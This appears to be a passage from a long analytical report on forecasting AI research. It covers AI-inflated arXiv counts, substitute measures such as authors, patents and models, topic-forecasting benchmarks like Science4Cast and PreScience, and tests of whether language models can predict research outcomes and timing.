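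These shares are almost certainly too low. He and Bu (2025) examined 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed AI use, though use of AI writing tools had risen sharply. About 70% of the journals they studied had AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure, but AI use grew about as fast there as at other journals. The jump from 4% to 25% in mathematics may therefore reflect more honest disclosure as well as more use.

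Researchers can also look for signs of AI use in the text of papers, but the large studies predate most of the surge. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.1 million preprints and papers, the latest from September 2024. Kusumegi (2025) used data from three preprint servers up to June 2024. Even a current estimate of machine-written text would not show how valuable the papers are, since a researcher can use a language model to write up a sound experiment.

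The most likely explanation is that both writing and research have sped up, but writing more so. Three quarters of the mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI don't credit it with a substantial contribution, which suggests that authors mostly use it for lighter work. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, expects a lot of papers "that are correct but that nobody cares about". Those are a harder problem for a forecaster than fake papers, because checking for errors or invented references wouldn't remove them.

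It seems safest to treat arXiv counts from before and after September 2024 as two different series. The older growth rate is a rough guide to the growth of research effort, at least in subjects whose authors already posted there. The newer rate mostly reflects how quickly papers are getting easier to produce. Growth may have sped up somewhat later than September 2024, since the three September totals don't show when the change happened.

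### Measures that might replace the count

Counting only highly cited papers would remove most of the junk, because few people cite it. But citations take time to accumulate, and waiting two years for the ranking to settle would use up much of the period covered by a one-to-five-year forecast. Counting only the citations from each paper's first year treats old and new papers equally, though it favours topics that attract attention quickly. A fixed-size list, such as the top 100, can show who writes the leading papers but not whether research is growing.

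*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies collect more citations than other AI papers, and disproportionately cite recent work and one another. Weighting a count of papers by citations would therefore give more weight to the work these companies choose to publish.

A stricter approach is to count only results that other researchers have reproduced. This would be a reasonable way to measure open academic research, but it would measure the frontier badly. Outsiders can hardly reproduce a model without its training code, so the count would exclude most of the notable models of 2025.

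Weighting papers by venue uses reviewers' judgement, and papers that no conference or journal accepts would count for little. It again adds a delay, because the preprint often comes first. Conferences' share of AI publications fell from 36.6% in 2013 to 23.8% in 2024, but Stanford HAI warns that the 2024 figure may partly reflect this lag. The study of Big Tech funding also found that large companies depend less than they used to on top conferences for citations and visibility, so venue weights could miss more and more of their work.

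A count of authors is more reliable than a count of papers, since AI tools can increase the number of papers much more easily than the number of authors. Boboris reports that submissions per author have risen sharply across open repositories, and an author count leaves out that growth. Stanford HAI reports 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025 and 50,460 in India, the next highest. But its data leave out China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country. Counting authors from their papers also misses people who join a company and stop publishing. As AI systems do more of the research, the number of people will become a worse measure of the amount of work.

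Counting models instead of papers avoids the literature, but the count is a poor guide to capability. Stanford HAI reports 119 notable models in 2023 and 95 in 2025, even though systems improved quickly over those two years. The counts for recent years are probably also incomplete, because Epoch AI compiles the list by hand and keeps adding older models. One of its criteria is a high citation rate, and citations take time to accumulate.

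Patents show commercial work, but they lag behind it, and their number is probably inflated too. The number of AI patents granted each year rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024, doubling about every 2.8 years. China accounted for 74% of the 2024 total and the United States for 12%, yet American patents received over half of all citations from later patents. Ten years after publication, 44% of Chinese AI patents still have no citation, compared with 19% of American ones. Part of that gap may arise because inventors everywhere tend to cite patents from their own country.

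Job postings are more up to date than any of these and can reveal growth at a company that publishes nothing. But they show hiring plans rather than research, and high staff turnover can also increase their number.

The measures can even move in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2024, AI publications rose by 6.3% and patents by 8.2%, while the number of notable models fell by 18%. Author counts and job postings are probably the best supplements to a paper count for estimating research effort, because a surge in papers that take little effort to produce barely affects them. To estimate capability, it makes more sense to test the systems.

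A topic's share of all papers can show whether it is growing if inflation affects every topic equally, but cs.AI grew more than three times as much as arXiv as a whole. Comparing topics within AI is better because their authors probably use AI tools at more similar rates. It also helps to check whether the number of different authors working on a topic has risen along with its papers.

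## Can anyone predict which topics researchers will take up next?

Active research topics tend to stay active, so a forecaster can say with some confidence which parts of AI will still be busy in a year or two. Surges of interest, which are what most people want to know about, are much harder to predict. Researchers have tried methods ranging from extrapolating from past figures to asking language models what comes next. Their reported accuracy can depend as much on how they test a forecast as on how they make it.

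### Extending a trend

The simplest forecast assumes that a topic's share of papers will keep changing at the same rate. A topic that grew from 4% to 5% of papers this year would reach 6% next year. Fitting a line through many months of data makes the forecast less sensitive to one odd month, but a straight line eventually predicts a share below 0% or above 100%. A logistic curve avoids this because it levels off, but its ceiling is hard to estimate until most of the surge is over.

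Neither method can predict a surge before it starts. Khanbayov and Kurban found almost no papers on diffusion models before 2021 and about 128 in 2022. The count rose almost sixfold in 2023, when even a forecast that it would double would have seemed bold. The number of papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, grew smoothly over the same years, so extrapolation would have worked much better there.

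Labelling topics as rising or declining has a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues used each topic's whole history to sort their 150 topics into rising, stable and declining groups, with image processing and genetic algorithms among the stable ones. A forecaster halfway through the period would have had only part of that history.

Burst detection looks for sudden jumps in how often a term appears. It assumes that a term has a normal rate and one or more higher rates, and finds the most plausible times when the term switched between them. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) points out that such methods describe a burst while it is happening. They can alert a forecaster early, but they don't predict the burst.

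AUGUR, another method that Gracia reviews, is designed to detect new topics before they have names. It identifies groups of existing topics that researchers are combining at an increasing pace, and predicts that a new topic will emerge from each. Its developers tested it on 1,408 computer science topics that appeared between 2000 and 2011. Its precision (the share of predictions that came true) was as high as 86% in the early years, and its recall (the share of new topics it caught) as high as 76%. Both were lower in later years, which the developers attribute to new topics that their reference list did not yet include.

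Precision is hard to interpret without the base rate. Gracia found that only 1.7% of the topics tracked in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, tripled within three years, compared with 13.5% of Khanbayov and Kurban's AI topics. The 27% precision of Khanbayov and Kurban's rule is twice the base rate for their AI topics, but would be about 16 times the base rate in PubMed.

The choice of candidates matters just as much. Gracia's detector picked 20 PubMed topics a year for six years, and 85 of the 120 picks at least tripled and reached 100 papers a year. Random picks would have produced an average of 1.8 such successes if drawn from all tracked topics and 26.7 if drawn from the detector's shortlist. Drawing up the shortlist therefore multiplied the expected number of successes by about 15, and the final ranking roughly tripled it.

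The figure of 85 is weak evidence that the detector can predict the future, because Gracia developed it when the outcomes were already known and has not published how it works. Gracia has also sealed six lists of predictions with public timestamps, to be judged in 2029 and 2030. Such tests are rare. Klavans and colleagues named ten research communities they expected to grow exceptionally after 2018 and promised to score the forecast later, but Gracia could not find the scores.

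### A map of AI concepts

A forecaster can also predict which ideas researchers will combine. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, turned this into a benchmark called Science4Cast, which grew out of a 2021 competition. They built it in four steps:

1. They collected about 143,000 papers, posted between 1992 and 2020, from four arXiv categories on AI and machine learning.
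2. A keyword program extracted phrases from the titles and abstracts. After cleaning, 64,719 phrases remained, which they treated as concepts.
3. They linked two concepts whenever a title or abstract mentioned both, and dated the link by the paper. The result is a semantic network, a graph of research concepts, with about 17.9 million distinct links.
4. They went back to the network as it stood one, three or five years before 2021 and took 10 million pairs of concepts that had no link yet. The task was to rank these pairs by their chance of having a link by 2021. A second version asked which pairs would appear together in at least three papers.

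The network has about 2.1 billion possible pairs, of which fewer than 1% had a link even at the end.

Most of the competing methods relied on hand-made features, numbers that a person chose to describe each pair of concepts. *Link Prediction of Artificial Intelligence Concepts using Low Computational Power* (Valente, 2022), a competition entry built on two laptops, defines a dozen. Suppose one concept already has links to 40 others, its neighbours, a second concept has 10 neighbours, and the two share 8 neighbours.

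- The degree of a concept is its number of neighbours, here 40 and 10.
- The preferential attachment index multiplies the two degrees, which gives 400. It reflects the idea that popular concepts attract more new links.
- The Jaccard coefficient divides the shared neighbours by all the distinct neighbours of the pair: 8 / 42, or 0.19.
- The Simpson coefficient divides the shared neighbours by the smaller degree: 8 / 10, or 0.8. It is high when nearly everything connected to the rarer concept is also connected to the more common one.
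- The Adamic-Adar index adds up 1 / log(degree) over the shared neighbours, so sharing a rare neighbour counts for more than sharing "neural network".

Most methods calculated such features for several successive years to also measure whether a concept was gaining neighbours. A program then learned from an earlier period which combinations of features had preceded a link. The best method combined a neural network designed for graphs with a large set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

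Other methods had to learn their own features. They converted each concept's position in the network into a list of numbers, 32 or 128 of them, and passed the lists for both concepts to a neural network. None of these methods beat the best ones with hand-made features. Even a formula with no learning at all, which simply adds the two degrees, did better than some of the learned methods. (Krenn and colleagues added the degrees because multiplying them gives zero for any concept that has no links yet.)

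Krenn and colleagues found this surprising and did not settle on a reason. Perhaps future links depend mainly on a few simple quantities, such as how popular the two concepts are and how many neighbours they share. Hand-made features provide these directly, whereas a method that compresses a concept's position into 32 numbers may lose them. One competitor found that the most informative feature was degree, the number of links a concept already has. Another possible reason is that learned methods need many examples, and only about 1–3% of the pairs became linked.

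Krenn and colleagues scored the rankings by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen pair that became linked above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best methods reached 0.93 for a single new link and more than 0.995 for pairs that went on to appear in three or more papers. Krenn and colleagues call the second result a "quasi-deterministic pattern" in AI research.

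### Why a high AUC can mislead

A forecaster with an AUC of 0.93 can still be wrong about most of the links it predicts. Suppose that 2% of the 10 million pairs, or 200,000, become linked, and that the forecaster sets a threshold that flags 80% of those pairs and 10% of the rest. It then flags 160,000 pairs correctly and 980,000 incorrectly, so only 14% of the flagged pairs become linked.

These rates are realistic for such an AUC. If the scores of linked and unlinked pairs follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.93 corresponds to catching 79% of the links at a 10% false-alarm rate. A stricter threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 41% of the links, and 45% of the alarms would be correct, rather than 14%. That would suit someone who wants only a short list of likely combinations and can accept missing most of the links.

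The base rate can also be lower than 2%. Valente's data cover about 94 million pairs of reasonably well-connected concepts in 2011. About 520,000 of them, or 0.56% of the unlinked pairs, gained their first link over the next three years. At this base rate, the same 80% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate would make only 4% of the alarms correct.

A model with an AUC of 0.995 can still have low precision. Under the same bell-curve assumption, that AUC corresponds to catching 91% of the true cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. If, for illustration, one pair in a thousand goes on to appear in three papers, about 8% of the pairs the model flags would do so.

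The popularity of some concepts also helps explain the near-perfect score. Two concepts are unlikely to go from no joint papers to three within a few years unless researchers already write about both of them a lot. Most of the 10 million pairs probably include at least one obscure concept, so a method can get most comparisons right by ranking popular concepts above obscure ones. The ten concepts with the most connections include "real world", "experimental result" and "large scale", which aren't research topics. It is easy to predict that a growing topic will soon appear in the same abstract as "experimental result".

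Accuracy also varies from period to period. Valente reports that the competition's example model, trained on links that formed between 2011 and 2014, had an AUC of 0.79 on other pairs from the same years, 0.72 on links that formed by 2017, and 0.88 on links that formed by 2020. Valente could not explain why it did best in the period furthest from its training data. A single test period is not enough to tell how well such a model will do in the next one.

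### Did the future leak in?

The concept list comes from papers up to 2020, although the forecasts start from as early as 2016. To make the list, a two-word phrase had to appear in at least six papers, and a longer phrase in at least three. So if a two-word phrase had appeared in only one paper by the end of 2017, its presence on the list shows that at least five more papers used it by 2020, which nobody could have known in 2017.

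One team reasoned that concepts with no links at the start of the forecast were "born in the future". It gave them the average features of concepts that had recently appeared, which raised the AUC by about 0.02. A real forecaster couldn't do this because the concepts' names would not exist yet.

Krenn and colleagues say they ran "numerous additional tests" to rule out data leakage, overfitting and duplicated papers or concepts, but don't describe the tests in the paper. They also acknowledge that a concept with no links at the start is certain to have at least one by the end, but consider the effect negligible.

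They are probably right about the score, at least for short forecasts. Only 1,247 of the 64,719 concepts, or 2%, still had no links in 2019, and some versions of the task use only concepts that already have at least 5 or 25 links. But the choice of list means the benchmark tests only whether a forecaster can predict new combinations of concepts known to matter by 2020. It can't test whether anyone could have predicted the concepts themselves, and some of the biggest shifts in AI research came with new vocabulary.

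### Which combinations will matter?

Most new combinations of concepts have little effect on a field. In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) therefore tried to predict which new pairs of concepts would be highly cited. Their project, Impact4Cast, covers optics and quantum physics rather than AI. It uses 37,960 concepts and links from 21 million papers, and describes each pair by 41 network features and 100 citation features.

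Gu and Krenn trained a neural network on pairs that had no link in 2016 to predict whether the papers joining them would collect at least 100 citations by 2019. They then tested it on 10 million pairs that had no link in 2019, checking its predictions against the citations those pairs had by 2022, and the AUC was 0.948. With the threshold lowered to 10 citations, the network identified 83% of the successful pairs at a 10% false-alarm rate, close to the rates in the example above.

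However, a pair can't collect citations until someone writes a paper about it, so a model that only predicts links would also score well. Gu and Krenn checked this by taking only pairs that did become linked and testing how well the network separated those with at least 100 citations from those with at most 5. The AUC fell to about 0.67, which means that the network ranked the highly cited pair first about two times out of three, even though leaving out the pairs in between made the task easier. The network had learned something about impact, but most of its apparent skill came from predicting which pairs researchers would study at all.

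The network's top suggestion among all pairs still unlinked in January 2023 was "renewable energy" with "cancer cell", which Gu and Krenn call a very high-risk bet. Both phrases are popular in their own fields, so the suggestion may only show how heavily the network relies on popularity. Gu and Krenn also trained models on three-year intervals and tested them one to five years out, and accuracy fell as the forecasts extended further ahead.

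### Forecasting shares of AI research

A funder can't tell from predicted links which topics will grow. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether topic growth can be predicted. The benchmark contains about 98,000 AI papers posted on arXiv between October 2023 and September 2025. Its seven tasks include predicting collaborators, citations and the content of individual papers. Two of the tasks are to predict how topics' shares of the literature will change between the first year and the second.

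A language model assigned each paper to one or more of 202 topics, such as machine translation, robot manipulation and retrieval-augmented generation (letting a model look up documents before it answers). Ajith and colleagues then compared several simple forecasts of each topic's change in share. They scored each forecast by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's total squared error to the total squared error from predicting the average change for every topic. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a score below 0 is worse than predicting the average. They also reported the correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

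| Forecast | R², single topics | Correlation, single topics | R², topic pairs | Correlation, topic pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight line through monthly paper counts | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Citations to the topic's recent papers | −2.37 | 0.61 | −2.74 | 0.43 |
| Authors' earlier papers | −0.05 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Authors' h-index | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.47 |

The h-index is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. The forecast based on it assumes that topics with more established authors will grow faster. For single topics, this forecast did best, though hardly better than a straight line. The straight line did best for the 4,334 pairs of topics, where the task is to predict the change in the share of papers covering both.

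These forecasts are weak. With an R² of 0.17, the typical error is only 9% smaller than if one predicted the average change for every topic. Forecasts based on citations ranked the topics better than any other method did, but were far off on the size of the changes. With ideal rescaling, their R² would be the square of the correlation, or 0.37. That rescaling requires knowing the outcome, but a forecaster who only needs to know which topics are gaining ground could use citations without rescaling.

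More accurate forecasts may be possible. Ajith and colleagues tested only simple methods on twelve months of history, and they mention more advanced methods as future work. Noise in the labels limits how accurate any forecast can be. When a second language model labelled 530 of the papers, the agreement score was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The topic list may also contain some hindsight, because the model that proposed it was a 2026 system with internet access, although Ajith and colleagues asked for topics that were active in the first year.

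An AUC above 0.9 in Science4Cast is compatible with an R² below 0.2 here because the tasks differ. When the task is to rank millions of mostly obscure concept pairs, knowing which concepts are popular improves a forecaster's score. That advantage disappears when the task is to predict changes in share, because a large topic whose share stays the same has a change of zero. Predicting changes in share is much closer to what people mean when they ask what researchers will take up next.

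### Asking a language model

Language models can also predict research by describing it in words, without a fixed list of topics. In another PreScience task, a model receives the earlier papers that most influenced a real future paper and must write that paper's title and abstract. A second model rates how similar the result is to the original, from 1 to 10. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 5.64, and 5.86 when it could search the earlier literature. Submitting one of the influential earlier papers as the answer scored 4.31. The task is easier than real forecasting, since knowing which papers a team will build on reveals much of its plan.

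Ajith and colleagues went on to simulate a year of AI research, one day at a time, starting from the literature of October 2024. Their program chose teams of authors, predicted which earlier papers each team would build on, and had GPT-5 write the titles and abstracts. It then added these invented papers to the literature, so that later ones could build on them.

Over six runs, the simulated papers were consistently less diverse than the real papers of the same months, and they became less novel as the year went on. Most of that decline disappeared when Ajith and colleagues compared the simulated papers only with the literature from before the simulation. This means the papers stayed about as different from the old literature but became more like one another. The lack of variety probably came from the model that wrote the papers, because the simulation's choice of authors and references was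 more varied than in reality. A forecaster who relies on such a simulation would tend to miss the unusual work that sometimes leads to new topics.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts for whole research communities. Its benchmark, IdeaForecastBench, covers 52 machine learning topics at twelve monthly dates from July 2024 to June 2025, or 624 episodes in all. In each episode, a model is given earlier papers on the topic and proposes up to five research ideas. The test then finds the ten most similar papers from roughly the next four months, and a second language model checks whether any of them matches the problem, the method and enough of the specifics.

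OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 49% of episodes when it worked directly from recent abstracts, and in 76% when it first condensed recent papers into a short summary and worked from that. All four models that Li and colleagues tested this way did better with the summary. The summary may have drawn attention to common themes, but it also covered up to 60 papers instead of 20, so the test doesn't show how much the condensing contributed.

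Allowing five attempts also inflates the models' scores. With the summary method, only 30% of GPT-4.1's idea slots produced a match. If each of five ideas had an independent 30% chance of matching, at least one would match 83% of the time.

Vague ideas are a more serious problem. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, had a match in 95% of episodes, far more than the stronger GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues had a language model rate how general the ideas were, from 0 to 12, without seeing the later papers. Qwen's ideas averaged 6.5 and GPT-4.1's 3.6. Across all the rated forecasts, the most general group matched a later paper about twice as often as the most specific (41% against 21%). Qwen still led under a stricter matching rule, but Li and colleagues caution that this doesn't rule out vagueness as the reason, since a broad idea can still match a particular paper closely.

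The matches are uncertain. In an earlier version of the experiment, eight people judged whether ideas matched papers, and on the main set of pairs they agreed only slightly more often than chance. A model given only older papers may also have been trained on the later ones. And an idea counts as a success even if it only continues work that was already under way. The 95% is therefore best read as how often a model can describe something a busy field will do within four months. The models tested are well behind today's best, so newer ones may produce more specific forecasts.

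Developers can also train a model for this purpose. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used conference papers from 2024 to train models to write proposals, then compared the proposals with papers from 2025. Training raised one model's similarity score from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100. But much of the model's apparent foresight came from a research question it was given, which was taken from the later paper. Without training, the model scored 62.6 from the question alone. Given only the background papers, it scored 51.3.

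The most convincing test of all these methods is to publish specific forecasts before the papers exist. Khanbayov and Kurban have done this for 2026 to 2028. Their rule flags five topics: models that reason at length before answering, AI agents, language models that also handle images or sound, retrieval-augmented generation, and world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. If the rule's past precision of 27% holds, one or two of the five will triple their annual paper counts.

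### From topics to capability

If the forecast about AI agents comes true, many more researchers will work on agents, and they will probably produce new benchmarks, tools and variants of existing methods. How much more capable the agents become will depend on how much each piece of work improves them, and predicting whether an idea will work is a separate problem from predicting which topics researchers will choose.

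Growth in a topic can even be a sign of difficulty. PreScience's topics include hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. The number of papers on hallucination could double whether researchers were making rapid progress or finding that nothing they tried worked.

Researchers' attention can also follow a new capability. The number of papers on language models rose sharply in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown millions of people what such models could do. The paper that led to the surge in diffusion research appeared in 2020, but the largest yearly increase in diffusion papers came in 2024. A forecaster who waited for these topics to grow would have learned about the new capabilities late.

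Topic forecasts are more directly useful to people whose decisions depend on what researchers work on. A conference organiser needs to know how many reviewers will understand agents in two years, and a funder may want to support a promising area before it becomes crowded, or one that others are leaving.

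## Can anyone predict which ideas will work, and when?

Researchers have also tried to predict results directly. Some tests involve predicting which of two methods will score higher on a benchmark, while others involve predicting whether and when a scientific advance will happen. Language models do fairly well at the first task once they have trained on past results. They appear much worse at the second, although flaws in the test itself probably explain much of the gap.

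### Choosing the better of two methods

Papers on machine learning usually compare a new method with older ones. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, turned these comparisons into a forecasting test. For example, a model reads about two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules and has to say which one succeeds more often. They built the test in four steps:

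1. A language model extracted methods and scores from papers at leading AI conferences and summarised each method without its results. For the older methods it went back to the original papers, because authors tend to describe their rivals briefly and sometimes unfairly.
2. They paired methods only within the same paper, so that both had faced the same conditions.
3. The method that won on more benchmarks counted as the better one. They dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks.
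4. They set aside 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair has at least one idea from after 1 June 2024, the date they give for the end of GPT-4.1's training data. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers.

The system searches for relevant earlier papers and passes them to a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the 6,000 pairs. It named the better method in 77% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 without this training scored about 52%, and training it to write out its reasoning first did not improve the result.

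GPT-4.1's score of 52% is probably better than random guessing, although Wen and colleagues describe it as no better, because their scoring rule was stricter than usual. Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Wen and colleagues asked each model every question twice, with the order reversed, and counted an inconsistent pair of answers as wrong. Someone who tossed a coin each time would score 25%, and a model that always chose the first option would score zero. An ordinary rule would count each inconsistent pair as half right, so GPT-4.1's ordinary accuracy would be between 52% and 76%, depending on how often it contradicted itself. Training helped, but it may have added less knowledge than the jump to 77% suggests.

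A model could also score well by taking shortcuts, such as picking the newer method, since researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the old ones. Wen and colleagues found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older method had won. They also had a language model propose hundreds of other shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised idea, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system scored 81% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% where it pointed to the wrong one. So shortcuts seem to matter somewhat, but they don't explain most of the system's skill.

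### Forty-five pairs and twenty-five experts

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing and divided them into five panels, one per topic. The panels judged 45 pairs by majority vote and got 48.9% right, while the system got 64.4%.

The experts were right on 22 pairs and the system on 29. With so few pairs, the 95% range runs from about 35% to 63% for the experts and from 50% to 77% for the system, so the difference could be luck. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the experts' score to 60%, or 27 pairs, but this selects the experts after seeing their results. The experts also took only nine minutes on each answer, much less than a researcher would take before committing months to a project.

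The consistency rule, by contrast, put the system at a disadvantage. Each expert answered once, so guessing would have earned a panel 50%, whereas the system lost credit whenever it contradicted itself. Its lead over the experts might well be larger than the scores indicate. The safest reading is that predicting results is hard for specialists too, and that a trained model is probably at least as good as a panel of them giving quick judgements.

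The test on unpublished ideas is more interesting, because nobody had selected those ideas for their success. It used 35 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, about half written by people and half by an AI system. Other researchers had already tested them, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline and removed ties, which left 33 pairs. The prediction system got 21 of them right, or 63.6%, with a 95% range of 47% to 78%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The score is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the baseline won. If it won 21 of the 33 comparisons, always picking the baseline would have scored just as well.

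### Learning from leaderboards

A later study suggests that the skill doesn't require a large model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used 11,488 pairs of ideas drawn from the leaderboards of PapersWithCode, a website that collected benchmark scores until it shut down. Each pair was compared on one benchmark rather than by a majority of several. After training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached 77.1% under the same consistency rule, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. The trained model was right about 71% of the time when the two scores were close and about 85% when they were further apart, as one would expect if it had learned something about how well methods work.

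However, the 77.1% doesn't measure foresight. Mule and colleagues split the ideas at random within each period, so the training set contains ideas from the same years as the test set. A model could learn from one 2023 paper which methods were performing best that year and apply that to another, which a forecaster in 2022 could not have done.

Their other tests are harder. On 705 pairs from outside language processing, with results from 2024 or later, the same model and GPT-5 both scored 46%, and the best of their trained versions scored 49%. Nearly all of the advantage from training disappeared. On the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, Mule and colleagues' best version scored 67.5%. They compare this with 51% for untrained GPT-4.1, but the trained system's 77% is a fairer comparison.

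One of their models learned to justify its choices on the grounds that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Nearly all the trained models also favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. Favouring newer ideas makes sense on a leaderboard, where later entries usually score higher, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two new proposals.

### Will it happen, and when?

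Predicting which of two methods will work better assumes that someone will try both. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test with broader questions about the future of science. It covers 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines, taken from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, popular lists of AI papers, and AI leaderboards. A language model turned the abstracts into 17,429 questions of four kinds, and a second model checked them.

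One of the advances is a type of compound that strengthens the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening side effects on the heart and breathing. CUSP asks which mechanism would make this possible, whether anyone would show it by December 2025, how a researcher might achieve it, and in what month the result would appear. The paper came out in December 2025, but GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, chose the wrong mechanism, answered that no one would show it by then, and predicted that the result would appear in November 2029.

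Its results for advances after the end of its training data, known as its cutoff, were:

| Task | GPT-5.4's result | For comparison |
|---|---:|---|
| Choose the right mechanism from four | 79.2% | 25% by guessing |
| Say whether a claim will come true by a given date | 49.1% | 50% by guessing |
| Propose a method | 5.0 out of 10 | 3.3 for similarity to the real method |
| Name the month | 9.5 months late on average | median 6.5 months late |

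The mechanism score is impressive, but the question provides a lot of help. Its description of the problem comes from an abstract written by people who already knew the solution, and the right answer is among the options. When GPT-5.4 had to propose a method itself, its proposals were usually plausible but not much like what researchers went on to do.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models can reason about science without being able to forecast it. The main evidence is the yes-or-no and date results, which both have serious weaknesses.

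### Are the yes-or-no questions any good?

The yes-or-no questions don't seem to measure foresight, because models did not do much better on advances from before their cutoff, which they may have read about. GPT-5.4 scored about 50% on those too, and the three other models with enough earlier data scored between 48% and 50%. Unrestricted web search raised GPT-5.4's score to only 60% on a sample of 500 advances. With the same search, it named the exact month about half the time, up from 3%, so it was evidently finding many of the papers.

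The trouble seems to come from the false claims. CUSP makes them by altering true ones, and labels them "no" because the abstract doesn't support them. In the opioid example, the altered question asks whether anyone will find compounds of the same type that do *not* strengthen the pain relief. CUSP labels this "no", but another laboratory could easily have found some, and the abstract of one paper can't rule that out.

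GPT-5.4's confidence ratings fit this explanation. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecaster's stated probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. With unrestricted search, GPT-5.4 scored about 0.02 on the true claims and 0.5 on the altered ones. It found the evidence for the true claims and then confidently accepted most of the false ones. Some of those errors were surely the model's own, since it also overlooked details that should have mattered, but the test measures careful reading more than foresight.

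Wu and colleagues do have some evidence that their questions are sound. People agreed with about 94% of the yes-or-no questions that the checking model had approved, though they judged them against the abstracts. In a separate study of 100 AI advances, people with the same background material as GPT-4o got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, while GPT-4o got 52.5%, so the questions can't be pure noise. But the participants answered after many of the advances had happened. They had to skip any they recognised, which relies on their noticing what they remember. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026. Wu and colleagues treat the lack of a difference around the cutoff as a sign that models make poor use of what they know, and don't consider whether the questions are at fault.

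### Why a good forecaster would look late

CUSP includes only advances that happened by March 2026, so its sample favors those that came early. A forecaster in early 2024 would also have had to consider advances that would take until 2030 or never happen.

A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose advances of a certain kind arrive at random after an average wait of three years, and a forecaster knows this. The best single guess for each wait is the median, about 25 months. Roughly half of the advances arrive within two years, and those take 11 months on average. If a test includes only those, the forecaster's guesses appear 14 months too late on average, which is worse than GPT-5.4's 9.5 months.

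Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the test "necessarily reflects its event selection process", but they don't correct for it. They warn that the models' late forecasts could delay investment in fast-moving fields. They also point out that always guessing the average date of the advances after a model's cutoff would beat every model, though nobody could have made that guess in advance. For GPT-5.4, those advances all fall within the seven months from September 2025 to March 2026, so the middle of the period is never far wrong.

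The models may still expect progress to come later than it does. CUSP includes some questions about events that had not happened when the models answered, which makes for a fairer test. One question was when an AI system would reach 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer, after the record had reached 79.6% in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than every model had predicted. But this is a single example that Wu and colleagues chose to show.

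### AI systems as general forecasters

CUSP's results seem odd given AI systems' record on other forecasting questions. The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest on current events that is open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August 2026 that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. According to AFP, they finished in the top two places in September.

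*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared the ten best AI systems with ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system.

Part of the contrast with CUSP is due to the age of its models. Five of the six date from 2025 or earlier, and even GPT-5.4 has several successors. The leading systems in these contests are also specialised for forecasting, although Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary models are only about six months behind them. The questions also differ, because contest organisers write theirs before anyone knows the answers and so can't select for things that happened.

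Winning the Metaculus Cup doesn't make a forecaster a good judge of research ideas. Alexander describes conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened, as an open problem for AI forecasters. Whether an idea would work if someone tried it is a conditional question, and nobody can score the forecast if the idea is never tried.

### The missing record of failed ideas

Models learn about research ideas mostly from papers, and researchers seldom write up ideas that fail. Suppose a field tries 100 ideas and 20 beat the baseline. If researchers publish all 20 successes and 5 of the failures, 80% of the published ideas work, compared with 20% of all the ideas tried. A model trained on these papers would predict that most new ideas will succeed. The drop from 77% on published pairs to 63.6% on unpublished ones fits this explanation, though 33 pairs are too few to confirm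 it.

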